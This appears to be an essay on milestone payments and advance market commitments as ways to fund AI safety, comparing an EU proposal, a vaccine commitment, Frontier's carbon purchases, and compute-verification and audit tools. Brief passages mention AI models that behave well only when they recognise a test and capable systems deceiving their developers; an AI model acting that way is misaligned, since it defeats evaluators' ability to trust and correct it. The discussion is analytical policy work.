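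The most developed proposal for milestone payments in AI safety is the EU Safe Generative AI Innovation Program, which Rehse, Valet and Walter put forward in December 2024. The EU would set a series of increasingly strict safety levels, based for example on how rarely a model makes false statements when the user asks for accurate ones. Models would also have to remain useful, because otherwise one that refused every request could qualify. The first developer to reach a level would receive a reward announced in advance, and the others could compete for the next level. Later levels would pay more.

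Any company, university or other institution could enter, although the EU might limit the contest to European ones or require winners to publish their models. Developers could change the model's architecture, training data or training process. A board of experts would advise on the levels, tests and rewards, and the rewards would be based on a survey of what developers say they need. Rehse, Valet and Walter suggest that the European Innovation Council, an EU fund for new technology, could host the contest.

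The EU plan shares its name with NASA's payments but works more like a series of races. NASA paid each partner for the steps it completed, regardless of the other's progress. Under the EU plan, a developer that reached a level a week after its rival would get nothing. Suppose two equally good developers would each need to spend $4 million to reach the first level. The reward would have to be at least $8 million to attract both. Paying each of them $4 million would cost the same, but a race would leave one with a $4 million profit and the other with a $4 million loss. The loser may not be able to afford the next race, so fewer developers could end up competing for the harder levels.

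Requiring winners to publish their models would spread the safety techniques and help rivals catch up. But it could discourage companies that hope to sell their models. Paying the first two or three developers to reach each level might be a better compromise, although the EU would then pay more than once for similar progress.

### Can safety improve as predictably as capability?

Rehse, Valet and Walter base their plan on an analogy with scaling laws, the regular patterns by which AI models improve with size and training data. These patterns let companies forecast the benefit of a larger model, which helped them attract billions of dollars. They propose using milestone payments to encourage developers to find and follow a similar path for safety.

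Scaling laws for language models mainly describe how well a model predicts text, a single quantity that developers can measure easily. Safety covers many kinds of behaviour, and some do not change steadily with scale. For example, performance on several Inverse Scaling Prize tasks fell as models grew, then rose again in even larger models. A funder that had planned milestones from the original results would have expected performance to keep falling, and might have paid for an improvement that larger models would have brought anyway.

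Rare failures are even harder to test for. Confirming that a model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and confirming a rate below one in a million takes about three million. The result applies only to situations like those in the test. Attackers look for situations the test didn't cover, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass despite being unsafe.

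Rehse, Valet and Walter argue that training fixes and filters cannot fully repair today's models, and that safety needs technological breakthroughs. But a breakthrough is hard to divide into steps in advance, because nobody knows what the intermediate results will look like. Developers might collect the plan's early rewards by improving filters, then find that this approach cannot reach the later levels.

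This would be less damaging if the early levels were worth paying for by themselves. A model that makes half as many false statements is useful even if it leads to no further progress, so factual accuracy seems a reasonable place to try the plan. The EU would also keep the money for the later levels if nobody reached them. Staged payment looks much less suitable for preventing a capable system from deceiving its developers, because a partial improvement may have little value and be hard to distinguish from better deception.

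### Grants with conditions

Some grants resemble milestone payments because the recipient does not get all the money at the start. One example is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s Challenge Fund, which supports research on AI safety and security. The fund originally paid at the end of a project, but AISI switched to monthly payments in arrears after applicants said that waiting would strain their cash flow. With monthly payments, a team spending $4 million evenly over two years must finance about $170,000 instead of the full $4 million, plus whatever it spends while each payment is being processed.

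The researchers still do the work before they are paid, but the monthly payments reimburse research costs and do not depend on a technical result. A team that competently tested a promising monitor and found that it did not work could still claim its costs. The fund is therefore push funding. Even a single payment at the end of the project would be push funding if the team only had to finish the agreed work, whatever it found.

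About a third of Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution in 2026, $52 million, depends on how many people the new organisation hires and how much computing power it needs. This protects Coefficient from giving Resolution more than it can use, but it ties the money to research inputs rather than results. Resolution could meet the condition without making any progress on alignment, or make a major discovery with a small team and never need the money.

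NASA's financing milestones are a less clear case of milestone payments. SpaceX received $10 million each time it completed a round of private financing, although raising money was not evidence that its rocket would work. These still count as milestone payments because raising the money was an agreed step toward a working vehicle, and later steps included technical tests. A funder could similarly combine an ordinary research grant with a milestone payment by reimbursing 80% of the costs each month and replacing the other 20% with a fixed sum, paid once another laboratory had made the tool work.

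## Advance market commitments: vaccines and carbon removal

Rocketplane Kistler struggled to finance its rocket partly because NASA would not promise to buy any deliveries. An advance market commitment (AMC) is a promise to buy from any company whose product qualifies. Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed AMCs in 2004 to encourage research on vaccines for diseases such as malaria, which mainly affect poor countries. The first AMC, launched in 2009, was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, the leading cause of severe pneumonia. In 2022 a group of companies launched Frontier, a fund they called an AMC, to buy the removal of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere.

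### The contract, clause by clause

Italy, the UK, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for the pneumococcal AMC. Gavi, an alliance that helps low-income countries pay for vaccines, ran the AMC, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, signed the contracts with manufacturers.

The contract began with a target product profile, which listed the minimum technical criteria for a vaccine. A vaccine covering the strains common in rich countries had been on sale since 2000, but poorer countries needed protection against other strains too. An independent committee ruled on whether each vaccine met the criteria. UNICEF signed contracts with GSK and Pfizer in March 2010, but according to Gavi's *1st supply agreements*, these remained provisional until the committee approved GSK's vaccine in April and Pfizer's in August.

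For ten years, a manufacturer could charge a tail price of no more than $3.50 per dose. On early doses it also received a $3.50 top-up from the AMC fund, so it earned $7 on each. Once it had used up its share of the fund, it had to keep supplying the vaccine at the tail price.

That share depended on how much the manufacturer agreed to supply. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a company that committed to X million a year got X/200 of the fund. GSK's first contract was for 30 million doses a year, or 300 million in total, so it got 15% of the fund, or $225 million. That paid for top-ups on the first 64 million doses. If GSK sold all 300 million at the original tail price, it would earn $1.275 billion including the top-ups, an average of $4.25 per dose.

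In return, Gavi guaranteed to buy only 20% of the agreed supply in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. Beyond that, sales depended on how many countries wanted the vaccine, so the manufacturers carried most of the risk of low demand.

The AMC fund also covered only a small part of the cost. Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* shows that Gavi paid UNICEF $448 million for the vaccine and related costs in 2019, and that $74 million of this came from the fund. If manufacturers had supplied 200 million doses a year for ten years at $3.50, the whole programme would have cost $8.5 billion. A funder that promises only the top-up needs someone else to pay the tail price.

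### How an AMC differs from a prize or an advance order

Unlike a prize, an AMC pays only when customers buy. In the earlier data-centre example, the maker of a device that passed every test but sold only 500 units would receive $3.5 million in top-ups instead of $70 million.

This protects the funder from mistakes in the specification. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) points out that a vaccine can meet every written condition and still have faults nobody thought to exclude. If countries have to contribute to the price, they can refuse such a vaccine, and the fund pays nothing. The need for a product may also disappear. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) gives the example of malaria: if genetic modification wiped out the mosquitoes that carry it, even an excellent vaccine would be useless.

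In the pneumococcal AMC this was a weak test, because countries paid only about 20 cents per dose and a government might accept even a mediocre vaccine at that price. But a higher charge could have kept out countries that needed a good vaccine. India, by far the largest eligible country, did not adopt the vaccine until 2017, and then only in five states. Kremer and colleagues estimate that national adoption in India would have expanded the programme by 53%. They calculate that abolishing the charge would have been worthwhile if it had raised the number of doses by just 5%, although they would keep a small charge for products that are harder to specify.

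An ordinary advance purchase, like an advance market commitment (AMC), promises to buy something that may not exist yet, but from a named supplier. In 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million doses of its COVID-19 vaccine if regulators authorised it. A rival with a better vaccine could not claim any of that money. An AMC is open to later entrants, and the Serum Institute of India won a contract under the pneumococcal AMC ten years after GSK and Pfizer.

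An advance purchase gives the chosen supplier more certainty but may not encourage it to produce quickly. Gros and Gros (2021), in *Incentives for accelerating the production of Covid-19 vaccines*, note that the EU's contracts fixed a total quantity for a given period. Expanding a factory quickly costs more than expanding it gradually, so manufacturers had no financial reason to deliver sooner.

### Why manufacturers hold back

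A manufacturer that has paid for research and a factory cannot recover the money by refusing to sell, so a powerful buyer can bargain the price down toward the cost of making one more dose. Economists call this the hold-up problem. If a manufacturer expects this, it will build too small a factory or never develop the vaccine.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder model how much capacity is lost when the manufacturer, rather than the donor, owns the factory. Each dose costs c to make, plus κ for the factory. The donor would want D(p) doses a year if each cost p. If the donor owned the factory, it would build capacity for D(c + κ) doses. An independent manufacturer pays the whole cost of the factory but gets only a share β of the gains from selling the vaccine, where β is its bargaining power, between 0 and 1. It therefore builds capacity for only D(c + κ/β) doses.

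Suppose c and κ are both $1, and the donor wants 300 − 50p million doses a year. The ideal factory would make 200 million. A manufacturer with half the bargaining power would treat the factory as if it cost $2 per dose and build capacity for 150 million. With a quarter of the bargaining power, it would build capacity for only 50 million.

A simple top-up can completely fail to solve this if there is only one manufacturer, because that manufacturer will eventually collect the whole fund, whatever the size of its factory. At $3.50 per dose, a factory making 150 million doses a year would use up $1.5 billion in about three years, and one making 200 million would do so in just over two. If the unspent money earns interest, the fund is worth the same to the manufacturer in both cases, so it has no reason to build the larger factory. Competition reduces the problem, because a manufacturer that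 builds too little may lose the money to a rival.

The pneumococcal AMC dealt with this by giving each manufacturer a share of the fund in proportion to the supply it promised. In the model, this adds rF/q̂ to the value of each dose of capacity, where r is the interest rate, F is the fund and q̂ is the target supply. With 5% interest, a $1.5 billion fund and a target of 200 million doses, it adds 37.5 cents. The manufacturer with half the bargaining power would then build capacity for about 169 million doses instead of 150 million. A contract that specified the size of the factory could bring capacity closer to 200 million.

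Kremer, Levin and Snyder were in the expert group that recommended the proportional shares, so they are defending their own design. Their argument is still convincing for a market with one or two suppliers, which Gavi had for nearly the whole programme.

### Products close to market and products far from it

Kremer and colleagues call a product technologically close when most of the research is finished, and technologically distant when much of it remains. The pneumococcal vaccines were close, since new versions were already in late-stage trials in 2007. The main task was to persuade manufacturers to build enough capacity to supply poor countries, and linking the money to promised supply suited that task well.

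A product far from market needs a larger commitment, because the reward has to cover the research and the high risk of failure. *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (2022) estimates how much a promise to buy an approved drug is worth to a company that has just discovered it. To make the discovery worth $10 million more, a funder would have to add about $109 million to the commitment for a drug treating an immune condition, and $469 million for a cardiovascular drug. A funder would probably also have to offer far more than the cost of development to interest companies in an assurance tool that nobody yet knows how to build.

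The funder of a distant product also knows less about what it will get. The specification is likely to contain mistakes, so it is more important that customers can refuse the product. With a close product, the funder can read the trial results, but the manufacturer knows much more about its own production costs, so the funder may have to offer a generous price to ensure that the manufacturer takes part.

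Another difference is how many suppliers the fund should reward. Gavi held back part of the money to attract more manufacturers, because competition could lower prices and protect against interruptions in supply. When a product is still far from market, reserving money for later entrants reduces the reward for the first company to succeed, so nobody may be willing to go first. Kremer and Glennerster's original plan therefore concentrated the money on the first successful vaccine and relied on the tail price to keep it affordable.

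Political pressure tends to favour products that are close to completion. A company with a nearly finished vaccine has a strong reason to lobby for an AMC and for a specification that suits its design. A politician who backs a distant product may be out of office before anyone delivers it. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several AMCs together, some for quick results and others for harder problems.

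### What the pneumococcal commitment bought

UNICEF awarded contracts in five rounds between 2010 and 2020. The table combines them by manufacturer.

| Manufacturer | First contract | Total doses contracted | Share of AMC fund | Tail price per dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | 2010 | 930 million | $697.5 million | $3.50, later $2.90 |
| GSK | 2010 | 720 million | $540 million | $3.50, later $3.05 |
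| Serum Institute of India | 2020 | 100 million | $75 million | $2.00 |

The fund closed in June 2020, although the contracts run until 2029. Usher (2020), in *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender*, reports that two days after the Serum Institute signed its contract, donors withdrew the remaining money and moved it to a fund for COVID-19 vaccines. About $188 million was left, based on the figures in the table.

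Annual purchases rose from 7 million doses in 2010 to 164 million in 2016, then stayed at around 150 to 160 million until 2019. They fell in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. By 2019, 60 of the 73 eligible countries had introduced the vaccine. The share of eligible children who received it rose from 1% in 2010 to 48% in 2018. Gavi estimated that the programme had immunised 184 million children by the end of 2018 and would avert more than 700,000 deaths by 2020.

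The estimate of deaths averted counts all the children saved by the vaccine, including some who would have received it without an AMC. To estimate what the AMC added, Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which prevents a severe form of diarrhoea and which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. For each vaccine, they divided coverage in Gavi countries by coverage worldwide and tracked the ratio from the year the vaccine first became available. Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine.

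If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. At three doses per child and an average benefit of 0.063 years of healthy life per dose, the loss would have been more than 12 million years of healthy life.

However, the AMC was not the only difference between the two vaccines. Gavi's first outcomes evaluation notes that the World Health Organization had strongly recommended the pneumococcal vaccine before the AMC began, and that separate programmes were helping countries to introduce it. The evaluation found that pneumococcal vaccine coverage was three to four times as high as coverage for rotavirus vaccine and another childhood vaccine, Hib, at the same stage, but could not attribute this to the AMC alone. The ratio Kremer and colleagues used also depends on how quickly wealthier countries adopt a vaccine. If they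 are slow, Gavi countries will appear to catch up sooner.

### Did it speed up research?

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) argues that the AMC was aimed at the wrong problem. Poor countries lacked the vaccine because it was expensive, and the companies developing new versions had started before the AMC existed. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020) concludes that the programme gave these companies little reason to work faster. An evaluation of the whole programme for Gavi also found no evidence that it had accelerated research on vaccines already in development.

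They did credit the AMC with encouraging manufacturers to put several doses in one vial, which lowered costs and helped increase supply. The AMC may also have helped attract the Serum Institute, since Gavi had reserved money for later entrants. But the Serum Institute also received substantial push funding, and its vaccine arrived too late to create much price competition during the programme.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder accept that the pneumococcal vaccine was close to market and defend the AMC mainly as a way to increase capacity. This is a reasonable defence of the programme. The AMC shows that manufacturers will expand production of a nearly finished product in return for a purchase commitment, but it provides almost no evidence for the original idea that such a commitment would lead companies to start years of uncertain research.

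Even capacity grew unevenly. MSF reports shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. GSK and Pfizer had built only enough capacity to meet their contracts, which relied on forecasts that were too low. UNICEF had also held back part of the forecast quantity for later rounds. Rotavirus vaccine had worse shortages, so the AMC may still have helped. But linking money to promised supply gives a manufacturer little reason to produce more than the buyer ordered.

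### Was the price too high?

MSF's second main complaint is that the AMC overpaid two large companies. GSK and Pfizer received 82% of the fund, and their tail prices fell by only about 15% in a decade. The designers had little information about the companies' costs. Without another supplier, Gavi had little power to demand lower prices. MSF says this one vaccine took up roughly 40% of Gavi's vaccine budget. If GSK and Pfizer had accepted $2 per dose from the beginning, Gavi and its partners would have saved up to $2.5 billion on the 1.65 billion doses the two companies agreed to supply.

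Kremer, Levin and Snyder reply that production cost is the wrong comparison, because a manufacturer also has to pay for the factory and may worry that a low price in poor countries will lead richer ones to demand a discount. Poorer countries in the Americas paid $12 or more per dose outside the AMC, and the US public health agency paid $137. Offering too little could have meant losing the vaccine, which would have been much worse than overpaying by a dollar or two.

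They calculate how much risk of refusal would have been worth taking to get the price down to $2. The answer depends on what else the money could buy:

- If the savings would buy a year of healthy life for $1,638, the average income per person in Gavi countries in 2009, the lower offer makes sense only if the risk of refusal is below 1.5%.
- If the savings would buy a year of healthy life for $150, the lower offer makes sense at any risk up to about 25%.

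The second case may be closer to Gavi's position, because its alternative was often to buy other cheap vaccines. The calculation also assumes that a refusal is final, but Gavi could have started with a low offer and raised it if nobody accepted, although this would have caused some delay. Kremer, Levin and Snyder think at least one company would probably have accepted less than $3.50, since both later continued selling at lower prices. A somewhat lower opening price therefore seems to have been worth trying, although nobody knows whether both companies would have accepted $2.

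### No clean comparison

Without the AMC, donors might have spent the same $1.5 billion on grants or ordinary purchases, and manufacturers might have expanded anyway. Gavi's final evaluators compared the vaccine with three others and thought the AMC had probably raised coverage, but also found it plausible that demand would have been high without it.

Kremer and colleagues respond that the vaccine was so cost-effective that even a small chance of speeding up adoption made the AMC worthwhile. At the initial prices, a year of healthy life cost $83. But this figure covers the vaccine as a whole, so it doesn't measure what the donors got for the top-ups. The rotavirus comparison allows a rough estimate of that. If the AMC was responsible for the entire difference of 12 million years of healthy life, the $1.3 billion in top-ups cost about $110 for each of those years, or about $1,100 if the AMC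 was responsible for only a tenth of the difference.

Neither figure includes the cost of the extra doses. The higher one is still below $1,638, so the AMC would count as highly cost-effective by the World Health Organization's standard. But it would be much worse value than buying more vaccine at $83 per year of healthy life, if manufacturers had enough to sell.

### Frontier's two kinds of purchase

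Carbon removal has even fewer natural customers than a vaccine for poor countries. Each tonne removed benefits everyone slightly, and nobody has to pay for it unless a law requires it. Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey launched Frontier in 2022 with $925 million, according to ESG Today's *Frontier Raises Over $900 Million for Carbon Removal Investments*. Stripe, a payments company, owns Frontier, which finds suppliers and arranges purchases for its members.

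Frontier buys from young companies through small prepurchases, usually worth $250,000 to $1.5 million. It pays them before they remove any carbon, and some may never deliver. These prepurchases are push funding, even though the buyer receives a claim to future tonnes. Frontier also gives research grants and ties some of the money to milestones.

More mature companies can get an offtake agreement, a contract to buy future tonnes at an agreed price if the company delivers them. These are usually worth $10 million to $50 million. A company can show the contract to investors to help raise money for a plant. Planetary, which adds alkaline minerals to seawater so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide, first ran a pilot project that delivered verified tonnes. In August 2025 Frontier announced a $31.3 million offtake with Planetary, with deliveries to start in 2026.

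Most of the money Frontier commits is now pull funding. Seven offtakes made up $254 million of the $264 million its buyers contracted in 2025. The small purchases still matter because they let Frontier observe a technology in use before committing large sums to it.

Frontier is a looser arrangement than the pneumococcal AMC. Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* lists criteria including carbon storage for more than 1,000 years, a path to a price below $100 per tonne, and a path to capacity above half a billion tonnes a year. Judging whether a company has a path to $100 per tonne requires a forecast, whereas an inspector can check whether a vaccine meets a technical standard. Frontier's experts choose the suppliers and negotiate a separate price with each, without a general tail price. Each offtake therefore resembles an advance purchase from a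 named supplier, although the pledge behind it is open to companies that do not exist yet.

This flexibility suits a distant technology. In 2022 nobody knew which methods would work, and permanent carbon removal had no independent registries or measurement standards. A contract with a fixed specification and price might have excluded the best methods or paid for tonnes that nobody could verify. But under Frontier's approach, a supplier cannot calculate its reward in advance and has to persuade Frontier's staff, much as it would a grantmaker.

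### What Frontier has bought so far

In June 2026 Frontier's buyers, who now include Anthropic, pledged another $915 million, raising the total to $1.8 billion. Frontier's *Progress*, a dashboard last updated in October 2026, shows $679 million in contracts for 1,835,427 tonnes, an average of about $370 per tonne. Suppliers have delivered 91,837 tonnes, or 5% of the amount contracted.

The dashboard does not show how much the buyers have paid. At the average contract price, the delivered tonnes would be worth about $34 million, but prices vary widely and buyers pay for prepurchases before delivery. Most of the $1.8 billion has been promised but not yet paid. This is normal for an AMC four years after launch, but it means the main results are yet to come.

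Deliveries are growing quickly from a low base. Suppliers delivered about 23,000 tonnes in 2025, roughly twice the 2024 total, and have delivered 63,800 since November 2025. In 2025 they started building plants that could remove 1.4 million tonnes a year. Frontier warns that some deliveries will be late or may never happen.

It is unclear how much of this would have happened without Frontier. By the end of 2024, its buyers had been the first customer for 26 of the 33 companies with prepurchases, and 9 of its 11 offtakes were the supplier's first. This suggests that Frontier often took risks before anyone else, although another buyer might have come later. CDR.fyi's *Reflecting on Progress* reports that Microsoft alone bought about 90% of all carbon removal credits in 2025. Suppliers could also benefit from the tax credits and the XPRIZE contest, so Frontier cannot account for all of the industry's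 growth.

Carbon removal may also lack buyers after Frontier's money runs out. Gavi and its member countries had an obvious reason to keep buying a vaccine at the tail price, since it protected their children, but no buyer has a comparable reason to keep paying for carbon removal without a law or subsidy. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) says the new money will go mainly to 10 to 15 large projects, through contracts lasting 8 to 10 years. Frontier will favour places where governments have passed, or are likely to pass, policies that would pay for removal once those contracts end. Frontier estimates that removing a billion tonnes a year would require hundreds of billions of dollars in annual purchases, so its $1.8 billion can only prepare suppliers for a market that governments would have to create.

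## What a purchase commitment for AI assurance tools would have to specify

Two proposals from 2026 would apply an advance market commitment (AMC) to AI safety. One would pay for devices that let a data centre run AI models but not train them. The other would subsidise the audit and interpretability tools that AI laboratories use. Neither proposal includes contract terms, so a funder would still have to decide what counts as one unit, who installs it, who certifies that it works, and how much demand to guarantee.

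### Devices that stop a data centre from training models

Training creates or improves a model, while inference is using the model to answer users. The AI Futures Project, a research group, wants to fit existing data centres with equipment that restricts them to inference. Delaney suggests an AMC for a set number of these devices, or a prize for a prototype that meets cost and quality standards.

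Verifying what an operator's AI chips have computed would require a system of several parts rather than a single device. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines one. The operator commits to records of what its chips have computed, and inspectors choose some at random and have separate machines repeat the work. If the declared model and input reproduce the recorded output, the operator was probably telling the truth about that piece of work. The system also needs physical isolation, memory wiping and a check on the total amount of computing done at the site.

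The most thoroughly costed part is the network tap, a device that copies traffic without interrupting it. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that about 150 taps could monitor every link between the outside world and a data centre with 200,000 AI chips, even with 100 times the expected traffic. The materials would cost $885,000, while a comparable data centre cost about $9.3 billion to build. Tapping the optical links between the chips would cost more, roughly 0.2% to 1.5% of the cost of the whole facility, or $19 million to $140 million for this one.

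These estimates suggest that an AMC should pay for each data centre, or each megawatt of its capacity, rather than for each device. At 150 taps per site, 20,000 taps would cover more than 130 data centres of that size, but if an agreement required one tap for every group of 256 chips, the same 20,000 would cover about 25. A manufacturer paid per device could not forecast its sales until negotiators had decided where the taps should go. Paying per device would also reward a design that needed five boxes over a better one that needed only one. It would make sense to pay only once the equipment covers every required link, because one unmonitored cable could make all the other taps useless.

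The operator would have to let someone install this equipment in a working data centre. In Cankaya's example, a group of 256 chips earns about $100,000 a day, so an hour's interruption would lose about $4,000 in revenue. Operators may therefore worry more about reliability than about the price of a tap, and the AMC might also have to cover installation and lost revenue.

Certification is harder than it was for vaccines, where one independent committee could rule for everyone. An inspecting government needs to know that the operator cannot train models in secret, while the operator needs to know that its models and its customers' data cannot leak through the tap. Cankaya suggests letting the operator attach its own tap to the inspector's, so that the operator can see every bit that leaves the building. The operator would then have less need to trust a certifier, but the inspecting government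 would still need someone to confirm that no traffic could bypass the taps.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) discusses three possible verifiers for US export controls on AI chips: the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, the exporters themselves, and accredited outside auditors. A rival government would be unlikely to trust the first two. An advance market commitment for devices that support an international agreement would therefore probably need a joint certifying body or separate approval from each side.

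### How close the hardware is

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies power monitoring and physical inspection as ready to deploy. But it finds that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty, such as chips that meter their own computing, still require research.

Power monitoring, one of the simpler tools, might detect most AI training runs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. These results come from simulated data centres, so a funder would want a trial in a real one before promising to buy thousands of meters.

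Proving which version of a model is running also looks feasible with current methods, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. An outside auditor could use such proof to confirm that the model in use is the one it tested. Developers want it too, because it would help them detect tampering, and Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype. An AMC for this tool might therefore pay for something that companies would develop anyway. The devices that most need a subsidy tend to be further from completion, because no company has had a reason to finish them.

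The taps in an inference-only system can use commodity hardware, since stock exchanges already record trading traffic with similar devices. But the complete system still had to be demonstrated in a data centre when Cankaya updated the estimates in April 2026. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a design for a tap that records fingerprints of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, but it leaves the method of repeating the computations to other work. An advance market commitment for that tap alone would therefore buy fingerprints that nobody could yet check by repeating the computations.

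Forecasts of when the rest will be ready are fairly optimistic. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the technology in the AI Futures Project's plan will take one to two years, though its author has recommended grants to organisations building that technology. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), expects verification of data centres to be possible within a few years with a serious effort. One scheme in the report requires both special hardware and a separate data centre that each side has verified. An AMC pays nothing until such work is finished, so the work would need other funding in the meantime.

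The Institute for Progress, or IFP, a US think tank, recommends other kinds of funding in a 2026 report on automated AI research. It describes verification technology as immature and says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on it. Its proposals include:

- A consortium of government, industry and charities would decide what to verify and by when, and give grants to technical teams.
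- The consortium would give developers access to AI hardware for testing. A single rack-scale system can cost over $3 million.
- Small prizes would reward well-defined results, such as identifying a computer's workload from its power use.
- A larger contest would give each team a research budget and a small cluster of AI chips. Teams would make mock agreements about how to use the chips, then win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that someone else had cheated.
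- The consortium would coordinate the construction of a pilot data centre whose workload outsiders could verify.
- DARPA and the National Science Foundation would run research programmes.

None of these is a promise to buy finished devices from any company that meets a specification. Ammann and Dalrymple's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, published earlier by IFP, also recommended a publicly backed research programme.

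IFP's sequence seems right. A small company could not afford a $3 million test system with only a promise of purchases far in the future, and the consortium would have to decide what the devices must do before anyone could write an AMC for them. A funder could still announce early that it intends to buy whatever passes the final tests, as NASA did with cargo deliveries, and fill in the technical terms later.

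A purchase commitment could begin sooner for data centres that protect models from theft. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design with one-way data links and strict separation between parts of the system, and concludes that builders could use proven technology today. However, these protections do not prove to a foreign government what the owner is doing inside the data centre.

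### Promising demand as well as price

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company would have to spend $30 million to develop a monitoring device and has a 50% chance of success. Each device costs $2,000 to make, and data-centre operators pay a tail price of $2,500. For simplicity, the AMC pays per device, with the funder adding $3,000 for each of the first 20,000 sold.

The company makes $3,500 on each device, or $70 million on 20,000. Allowing for the chance of failure, its expected margin is $35 million, $5 million more than the cost of development, so the company invests.

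If buyers take only 10,000 devices, the expected margin falls to $17.5 million and the company does not invest. The funder has kept its promise in both cases, because it guaranteed a price, not a number of sales. To break even, the company must expect to sell about 17,150 devices. It would also not invest if it expected a rival to take half the market.

Sales of an inference-only device depend mostly on politics. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that monitoring can show whether a state has broken an agreement but cannot give it a reason to stay in one as technology, leaders and relative power change. If an agreement collapses after two years, the market for the device collapses too, however well the device works.

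The funder could raise the top-up to $5,500, which would let the company break even on 10,000 sales. But if operators bought 20,000 after all, the funder would spend $110 million instead of $60 million.

Guaranteeing a minimum number of sales would be cheaper. Suppose the funder promises that, if the device passes its tests, it will pay the company $3,500 for each sale short of 18,000. The company does not have to manufacture devices that nobody wants. The table shows what the funder would pay for a successful device, and what the company would expect to earn before it knew whether development would succeed.

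| Devices sold | Top-ups | Payment for missing sales | Total cost to funder | Company's expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $60 million | Nothing | $60 million | $35 million |
| 10,000 | $30 million | $28 million | $58 million | $31.5 million |
| None | Nothing | $63 million | $63 million | $31.5 million |

The expected margin now exceeds $30 million regardless of demand, so the company invests. But in the last row, the funder pays $63 million for a device that nobody installs. The AMC has become a prize, and the funder is no longer protected by paying only when customers buy.

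A contract could keep some of that protection by making payment depend on why sales are low. If no agreement or law requires operators to monitor their data centres by, say, 2031, the funder would pay for the missing sales, because the company could not have prevented the shortfall. If operators have to install monitoring but choose a rival's device, the company would get nothing extra. The company would therefore bear the risk of making a poor device, while the funder would bear the political risk, which a large foundation or a government can judge and absorb more easily than a small manufacturer.

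Gavi guaranteed only a small part of the vaccine doses it contracted for, but it could reasonably expect countries to want them. The funder of an inference-only device would need to offer a much larger guarantee.

### Paying for software that costs nothing to copy

Under the other 2026 proposal, donors would top up the price when qualifying laboratories use tools that meet a specification, until the top-ups reach a fixed total. Candidate tools include interpretability software, systems for outside audits, and secure computing clusters. The proposal does not define a qualifying laboratory or a unit of use.

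Paying per copy would work badly for software because copies cost almost nothing to make. A laboratory could install a tool on 10,000 machines and never look at the results, and the vendor could collect 10,000 top-ups. Paying per hour of use would be little better, since a laboratory can run a program overnight for no purpose. Paying a percentage of the price would also be open to abuse. If donors covered 60%, a vendor could charge $1 million, collect $600,000 from them and quietly return most of the laboratory's $400,000.

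A completed independent audit is a better unit to pay for. The donors could pay the toolmaker a fixed sum each time an auditor used the tool to reach a signed conclusion about a model. The auditor should choose the tool, because a laboratory has a reason to prefer one that finds few problems. Someone would have to install the tool inside the laboratory, where it could access the model without exposing company secrets. A separate body would have to certify that the tool's results were reliable.

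Suppose, again with invented figures, that an audit tool costs a company $10 million to develop and has a 50% chance of success. The company then needs a margin of $20 million if it succeeds. If ten laboratories each have one audit a year for four years, it must earn $500,000 per audit. If only five take part, it must earn $1 million per audit. With so few customers, the company depends heavily on each one, so donors might have to guarantee a minimum number of audits.

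The tail price also works differently for software. After the top-up money runs out, a vaccine manufacturer still has to cover the cost of each dose. A software company could give its program away, but it would have to keep updating the program to work with new models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. A contract that required a free licence without paying for maintenance could leave auditors with a tool that no longer worked, so an annual support fee with a fixed ceiling would be safer.

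A tool's readiness depends on what the audit has to establish. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, they can rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Tools that make today's audits faster are therefore close to market, while tools for the higher levels are a long way off.

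Interpretability software that correctly explains a model's behaviour is also a long way from being developed. A donor could more easily commit to buying tools that let an auditor study a confidential model without copying it.

### Whether audit laws will create the market

A funder may not need to subsidise demand that the law is about to create. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large AI developers' safety practices from 2028. A company that builds audit software can therefore tell investors when its customers will need it, but the maker of an inference-only device cannot.

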